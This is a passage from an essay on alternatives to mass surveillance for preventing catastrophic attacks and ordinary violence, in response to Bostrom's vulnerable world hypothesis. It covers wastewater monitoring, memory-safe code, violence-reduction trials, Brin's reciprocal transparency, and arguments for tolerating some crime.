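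Monitoring for germs can detect disease early without identifying anyone. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London sewage before any doctor had reported a case of paralysis there, and the health service offered an extra vaccine dose to every child in the city aged one to nine. A sewage sample mixes waste from thousands of people, so it shows that a disease is present without showing who has it. Sampling becomes more intrusive as it moves closer to a single building. The Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) includes a new approach to monitoring disease, and the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in public money and company commitments for using AI against biological threats. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that this use of AI deserves at least as much attention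 as AI's dangers.

Removing software flaws that hackers could use protects hospitals, power plants and laboratories without anyone having to monitor hackers. Google began writing most new Android code in programming languages that prevent common memory errors, and the share of Android's security flaws caused by these errors fell from 76 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report, has separate chapters on prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience. As the title suggests, attackers have less to gain from releasing a germ in a country that can contain it. That may deter a state or an organized group with political aims. It won't deter someone who wants to try anyway, but containing the outbreak would still save lives.

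Defenses could still fail, and Bostrom thinks that protection against nuclear explosions may be impossible. In "d/acc: one year later" (2025), Buterin also worried that superintelligent AI might arrive before the defenses were ready. He proposed a way to reduce the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would work only with weekly authorization from several international bodies. These bodies would have to authorize all the chips or none, so they would not need to know what anyone was computing. But the proposal would give a few institutions power over an entire industry, which fits poorly with Buterin's preference for decentralization.

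### Fewer people who attack

Several programs have measurably reduced ordinary violence without monitoring the population. In Liberia, Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan recruited 999 men in Monrovia who were at high risk of crime and violence. They randomly assigned each man to receive eight weeks of group therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither. The therapy taught the men to control their anger and plan ahead. Ten years later, the researchers found that thefts, robberies and drug dealing had fallen by about half among men who had received therapy. The effects lasted longer among those who had also received the money. *Becoming a Man*, a Chicago program for teenage boys, used similar methods. In two randomized trials, it cut arrests for violent crime by 45 to 50 percent while it was running, but that effect later faded.

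Changing a place can also reduce violence. In Philadelphia, Branas and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 541 vacant lots to be cleaned and planted, cleared of trash only, or left alone. In the poorest neighborhoods, gun violence around the treated lots fell by about 29 percent.

None of this directly addresses violence at home. The best evidence on preventing it comes from rural South Africa, where Pronyk and colleagues (2006) tested a program in eight villages. Poor women received small business loans and attended sessions on relationships, violence and HIV. After two years they were 55 percent less likely than similar women in comparison villages to report violence from a partner in the past year. The margin of error runs from a 9 percent reduction to a 77 percent reduction, and the result relies on what women were willing to tell interviewers. Still, the program affected violence that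 no street camera would have recorded. A woman with her own income may find it easier to leave, and knowing this may deter her partner.

Programs like these reduce the number of attacks but can't reliably prevent any particular one, so they are much less useful against the biologist than against ordinary violence. Ćirković proposes to shrink the apocalyptic residual by deradicalizing people drawn into totalitarian movements, but by Bostrom's calculation even halving it would remove little of the risk.

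### Letting everyone watch

The science fiction writer David Brin accepted that surveillance would spread and asked who should control it. He answered that everybody should be able to watch everybody, an idea called reciprocal transparency. Researchers also use the word *sousveillance*, or watching from below, which the engineer Steve Mann popularized.

In May 2020, the Minneapolis police first described the death of George Floyd as a medical incident during an arrest. Darnella Frazier, a 17-year-old bystander, had filmed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck for more than nine minutes, and her video helped convict the officer of murder. Several bystanders had asked the police to stop, but they had no power to intervene, and Floyd died.

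The essay *The Transparent Society* applies Brin's idea to Bostrom's problem. If someone discovered how to make a species-ending virus with common equipment, laboratory workers could watch one another and notice a colleague who read about the method, seemed unusually moody and went to work at three in the morning. The government might never need to recognize the danger. This could work in a shared laboratory, but the biologist in the rented unit has no colleagues, so strangers would have to watch her.

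Reciprocal transparency would still record the inside of every home, and it would let far more people see the recordings. It partly answers the republican worry about unchecked power, because people could watch officials too. But it would reduce privacy more than any other proposal. A woman who had fled a violent partner could not hide her new address from him. People also could not watch everything that was recorded. If everyone on Earth spent eight hours a day watching a different person, each person would still go unwatched for 16 hours, so machines would have to do most of the interpreting.

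One commenter on the essay expects any real attempt to stop halfway, with ordinary people fully visible and the powerful exempt on grounds such as national security. The essay's author replies that a half-finished attempt should be reversed completely. But those exempted would have to agree to give up their advantage, and they would be better able than before to watch anyone organizing against them.

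| Measure | Bomb of glass and a battery | Virus in the rented unit | Assault in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoints | No effect, because the ingredients are everywhere | Stop her if she needs something that a seller screens | No effect |
| Tools with built-in limits | No effect | Stop her if she relies on a new DNA machine | Little effect, since he has other weapons |
| Defenses | None known | Could contain the outbreak without identifying her | Almost none |
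| Social programs | Slightly fewer attackers | Slightly fewer attackers | Fewer assaults, with no guarantee in any one home |
| Reciprocal transparency | Works only if someone notices in time | Better odds, since she needs six months | Visible to everyone, but help may come too late |

### Does protection have to be general?

Bostrom replies that none of these measures is a general solution. Perfect DNA screening would not protect a country if the next black ball had nothing to do with DNA.

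The generality of watching everyone matters only if a weapon is likely to appear that nobody could foresee early enough to prepare for, that attackers could make cheaply from common materials, and that no affordable defense would work against. Otherwise, people can design a measure for the weapon they foresee, control the rare ingredient it needs, or build the defense. Someone who gave each of the three conditions a one in four chance, and treated them as independent, would expect one new weapon in 64 to meet them all. The real odds are unknown, and the conditions may tend to occur together, which would make such a weapon more likely than this estimate suggests. An argument for watching everyone has to give reasons to expect this combination, not just dangerous technology in general.

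Surveillance is also less general than it seems, because a camera records any kind of preparation but the software has to be told what to look for. In a world where Szilard had just discovered the easy bomb, a system that watched everybody would have recorded people handling glass, metal and batteries, as they did every day. Bostrom can answer that an existing system could start looking for the new pattern within hours of the discovery, whereas a vaccine or a licensing scheme takes months or years. This speed is an advantage only if the authorities hear about the weapon before an attacker uses it. It matters less if the technology is hard to use for the first few years, because governments would then have time to find a narrower response.

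### Accepting some crime

The remaining alternative is to tolerate some harm. In "Should We Make Crime Impossible?" (2013), the legal scholar Michael Rich considers technology that would stop people from breaking the law at all, such as a sensor that prevents a drunk driver from starting any car. One argument for holding back is that eliminating every risk would take away too much else. Societies already accept preventable deaths for this reason, for instance by allowing people to drive at speeds that kill. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword also argues that a community in which people do right because they see reasons to do so loses something if technology leaves them no alternative.

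The sociologist Émile Durkheim argued in 1895 that some crime is normal in any healthy society, because a society rigid enough to eliminate it would also be unable to change. His example was Socrates, whom Athens condemned under its laws and whose crime, independence of thought, helped prepare a new morality. The argument works for laws that may be mistaken. But a society can reform its laws without murder or domestic assault, and a guardian that could prevent only those crimes would still leave people free to dissent as Socrates did.

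Tolerating some violence also harms people who never agreed to it. Protecting the privacy of the home puts women at greater risk than men, because so much of the violence against women happens there. Defenders of privacy therefore have a duty to support alternatives that work, such as income, shelters and police who act on reports. Tolerance is hard to defend when a narrow, unintrusive measure could prevent the harm. Drunk driving kills about 12,000 people a year in the United States, and a reliable sensor that stored nothing would take little freedom from sober drivers.

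The case for tolerating crime assumes that each failure to prevent it does limited harm and that society survives to learn from it. This holds for burglary and even for murder. But consider an attack that killed 1.2 billion people, Bostrom's threshold for devastation. A one in 3,000 chance of such an attack each year would mean an average of 400,000 deaths a year, about as many as homicide causes now. If the chance were higher, a society that worried about murder but accepted the risk of such an attack would have its priorities backwards, even without counting what the survivors would lose.

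That comparison justifies spending a great deal on preventing mass killing, but it doesn't by itself justify cameras in kitchens. For a virus, the money could go to screening, filters and vaccines, which would also help against natural epidemics. Gronvall agrees, and considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many. She wants more investment in vaccines and hospital preparedness whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate. A society would have to choose between losing cities and watching the people who might destroy them only if it faced a weapon like the glass-and-battery bomb.
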